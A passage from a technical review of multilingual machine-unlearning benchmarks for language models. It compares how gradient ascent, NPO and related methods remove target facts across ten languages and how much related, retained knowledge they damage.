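The benchmark has 80 pairs of Wikipedia topics, 50 for global forgetting and 30 for language-limited forgetting. The model should forget one topic in each pair and keep the other, which is closely related. For example, Hurricane Helene can be paired with Hurricane Milton, and the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics with the closing ceremony. All the topics became news after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the original model is unlikely to have been trained on them.

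Shao and colleagues then paired individual facts with the same kind of question and answer, producing 500 pairs for global forgetting and 300 for language-limited forgetting. Each fact has a main question and three rewordings in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the main questions in all ten languages, including the facts to forget and the facts to keep. It then unlearned in one language at a time, with forget and retain examples only in that language. The model had therefore learned the facts in all nine languages held out from unlearning.

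The main accessibility score uses ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap. For unlearning language $s$ and query language $t$, it is

$$A(s,t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\text{ROUGE-L}(\hat a_{i,k},a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the correct answer for fact $i$, $\hat a_{i,k}$ is the model's answer to the $k$-th wording of the question, and $N$ is the number of facts. The forget facts and the retain facts each get their own score, from 0 to 1.

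A model trained only on the retain set scored 0.208 on the forget facts, so the target for global forgetting is about 0.21, not zero. Language-limited forgetting has no such reference model, because a model that learned a fact in nine languages might also be able to state it in the tenth.

### Global forgetting: near zero is too low

Gradient ascent in English or Japanese brought the forget scores close to zero in all ten languages. Gradient ascent in Arabic left an average forget score of 0.221 in the other nine. A model that never learned the facts would score almost exactly the same, so the higher score doesn't show that unlearning in Arabic failed.

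The retain scores show that the near-zero results came from broad damage. The table averages over all ten unlearning languages:

| Method | Forget facts, unlearning language | Forget facts, other languages | Retain facts, unlearning language | Retain facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Retain-only model | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
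| Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Gradient difference | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

After gradient ascent, the model did as badly on facts about Hurricane Milton, which it should have kept, as on facts about Hurricane Helene, which it should have forgotten. Some of its answers may have been gibberish, a side effect that Skow and colleagues measured directly. The Arabic run was damaged too. Its retain score in other languages fell from 0.76 to at most 0.47, a limit that assumes the runs in the other nine languages all scored zero.

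Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads incompletely, because the forget scores are higher in the other languages than in the unlearning language. Comparison with the retain-only model suggests the opposite. All six methods they tested, including two variants that put extra weight on the facts hardest to forget, averaged below that model's score of 0.208 in the other languages.

Some language pairs show incomplete forgetting. Unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference left a score of 0.519 in English, while unlearning in English with the same method left only 0.009 in Bengali.

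The more consistent problem is that models lose retain facts outside the unlearning language. NPO barely changed the score on these facts in the unlearning language but roughly halved it in the other languages. A model that had never learned the retain facts would probably also score about 0.21 on them, since they closely resemble the forget facts. On that assumption, NPO preserved 96% of what the model had learned about the retain facts in the unlearning language and 33% in the others.

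### Language-limited forgetting: no method stopped at the boundary

Here a good method would have a low score for the forget facts in the unlearning language and high scores everywhere else.

| Method | Forget facts, unlearning language | Forget facts, other languages | Retain facts, unlearning language | Retain facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.802 |
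| Gradient ascent | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.157 |
| Gradient difference | 0.050 | 0.179 | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.038 | 0.097 | 0.761 | 0.327 |
| SimNPO | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.807 | 0.346 |

Even after the best method, the model scored only 0.179 on the forget facts in the other languages, where it should have stayed near 0.807.

NPO in Arabic is the clearest example of the damage to retained facts, which afterward scored 0.596 in Arabic but averaged only 0.030 in the other nine languages. A developer who tested only in Arabic would find that the model could still answer a fair number of questions about the related topics, but an English or Thai speaker asking about the same topics would get almost no answers that matched the correct ones.

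The training setup made this likely. The retain examples were only in Arabic, so the loss did not penalize damage to the other languages. Shao and colleagues also chose the training settings and the stopping point using only scores in the unlearning language, so a run could be selected as the best even if it ruined the other nine languages.

A general test in every language isn't enough to show that forgetting was selective either. After gradient ascent meant to limit forgetting to one language, the model's score on the Belebele reading test across the ten languages fell only from 80.9% to 78.7%, but its scores on the facts it was supposed to retain fell to 0.157 or less. Testing selectivity requires questions about closely related facts, asked in languages that had no unlearning examples. The wording matters too, because rewording the questions lowered retain scores in the unlearning language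 by up to 20.7 points out of 100.

#### Lost facts or answers in the wrong language?

A retain score of 0.030 is probably far below what guessing would give. The model may often have replied in Arabic, and scoring by word overlap would count those replies as lost facts.

Some evidence for this comes from the runs where English was the unlearning language, the only ones in which Shao and colleagues also used a language model to judge the answers. After language-limited forgetting with NPO, the average judge score for the retain facts in the other nine languages fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74.

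Retention looked much worse when measured by word overlap. In a separate breakdown of three topics each for English, Chinese and Japanese, NPO's average retain score in other languages was 0.286. Scores varied so little between topics that the three English ones can't have averaged more than about 0.42. Before unlearning, word overlap and the judge's scores had nearly agreed. A switch to answering in English would explain the gap, though a lenient judge might account for some of it. If so, the model still has the knowledge, but it is worse for a Thai speaker who gets an answer in English.

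After NPO in English, the judge's scores on the forget facts fell from 0.92 to 0.10 in English and from 0.85 to 0.11 in the other languages, confirming that the forgetting spread beyond English. The method therefore clearly failed to limit forgetting to one language. It would have been a good result if the goal had been to forget the facts in every language, though the forgetting was somewhat too strong.

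### FAME: actors who exist in one language

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 fictional actors and film directors who each exist in only one language. There are 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each person has 20 facts, such as a birthplace, breakthrough film or phone number, with one question per fact.

The data can be split so that the model must forget either whole people or individual facts. With the second split, it might have to forget an actor's address but keep the same actor's awards. That split resembles many real requests better than TOFU does, because a person may want only some details removed.

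FAME seems well suited to testing whether forgetting can stay within one language. A researcher could unlearn the Italian actors and check whether the model still knew the French ones. But Savelli and colleagues report no result for removing a target in one language while keeping the rest, because their forget sets covered all five languages at once and they combined the scores across languages. They also never ask about an Italian actor in French, so their experiments can't show whether the same fact would survive in another language.

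The combined results do show how hard selective removal was even without a language boundary. The table gives the overlap between the answers of Llama-3.2-3B and the correct ones, measured with SacreBLEU on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Whole people: forget | Whole people: retain | Single facts: forget | Single facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.2 | 49.8 | 47.6 | 47.3 |
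| Retain-only model | 29.2 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 50.6 |
| More training on the retain set | 43.3 | 51.4 | 39.5 | 47.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 49.7 | 50.1 | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| Gradient difference | 40.4 | 50.3 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| "I don't know" training | 32.4 | 50.4 | 39.5 | 47.8 |

Retained knowledge was well preserved, but most methods removed little of what they were meant to remove. When the target was a whole person, gradient difference left a residual access of 0.56 and "I don't know" training left 0.16. However, "I don't know" training produces refusals, which reveal that the person was in the model's training data. When the target was a single fact, gradient difference did barely better than further training on the retain set.

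Savelli and colleagues report identical single-fact scores for "I don't know" training and extra retain training, and two other measurements also match. This may be a copying error, so it's unclear how well refusals worked there.

### Can one method do both?

Global forgetting conflicts with language-limited forgetting because it requires low scores on the forget facts in other languages, where language-limited forgetting requires high ones. Shao and colleagues used the same kind of training for both goals, with forget and retain examples in a single language and nothing in the loss to distinguish the goals. A method that spreads forgetting well to other languages under this training will therefore fail to limit it to one language.

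Forgetting can stay within one language. In the ten-language TOFU experiment by Farashah and colleagues, unlearning with NPO in Arabic lowered the probability of the right answers in Arabic from 0.91 to 0.26. In the other nine languages, where the model had also learned the facts, the probabilities stayed between 0.82 and 0.96. Scores for retained authors were between 0.91 and 0.97 in every language. Residual access was about 20% in Arabic and averaged 93% in the other languages.

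Differences in setup probably explain much of the contrast. Farashah and colleagues removed two of 200 authors, while Shao and colleagues removed as many facts as they kept. Farashah and colleagues set NPO's $\beta$ to 1, while Shao and colleagues used 0.1 or 0.5, and a smaller value makes NPO behave more like gradient ascent. The two studies also used different models. A matched stopping rule, like the one Skow and colleagues use, would help separate the effect of these choices from the effect of stronger unlearning.

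The settings that kept NPO's forgetting within one language also made it poorly suited to global forgetting, even with English as the pivot. Neither study shows NPO achieving both goals with one model and one set of facts.

Lizzo and Heck's subspace method is the only reported candidate for supporting both forgetting across languages and forgetting within one. Removing the shared part of the weights affected every language, while removing a language-specific part affected mainly one and left the others with almost no loss of utility. A developer could therefore choose between the two kinds of forgetting by choosing which part to remove.

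This is promising but has little support. The learning languages are not stated, and the October paper by Lizzo and Heck restates the same experiment and adds no new test. Neither paper checks closely related facts in each language, which the methods in Shao and colleagues' experiments heavily damaged.

A simpler approach would be to use the training data to set the language boundary. To remove a fact only in Arabic, a developer could put the Arabic version in the forget set and the other nine versions in the retain set. Shao and colleagues didn't try this, although their benchmark already contains the translations. For a new request, the developer would need a version of the fact in every language where the model should retain it, so forgetting in one language could require as much translation as forgetting in all of them.
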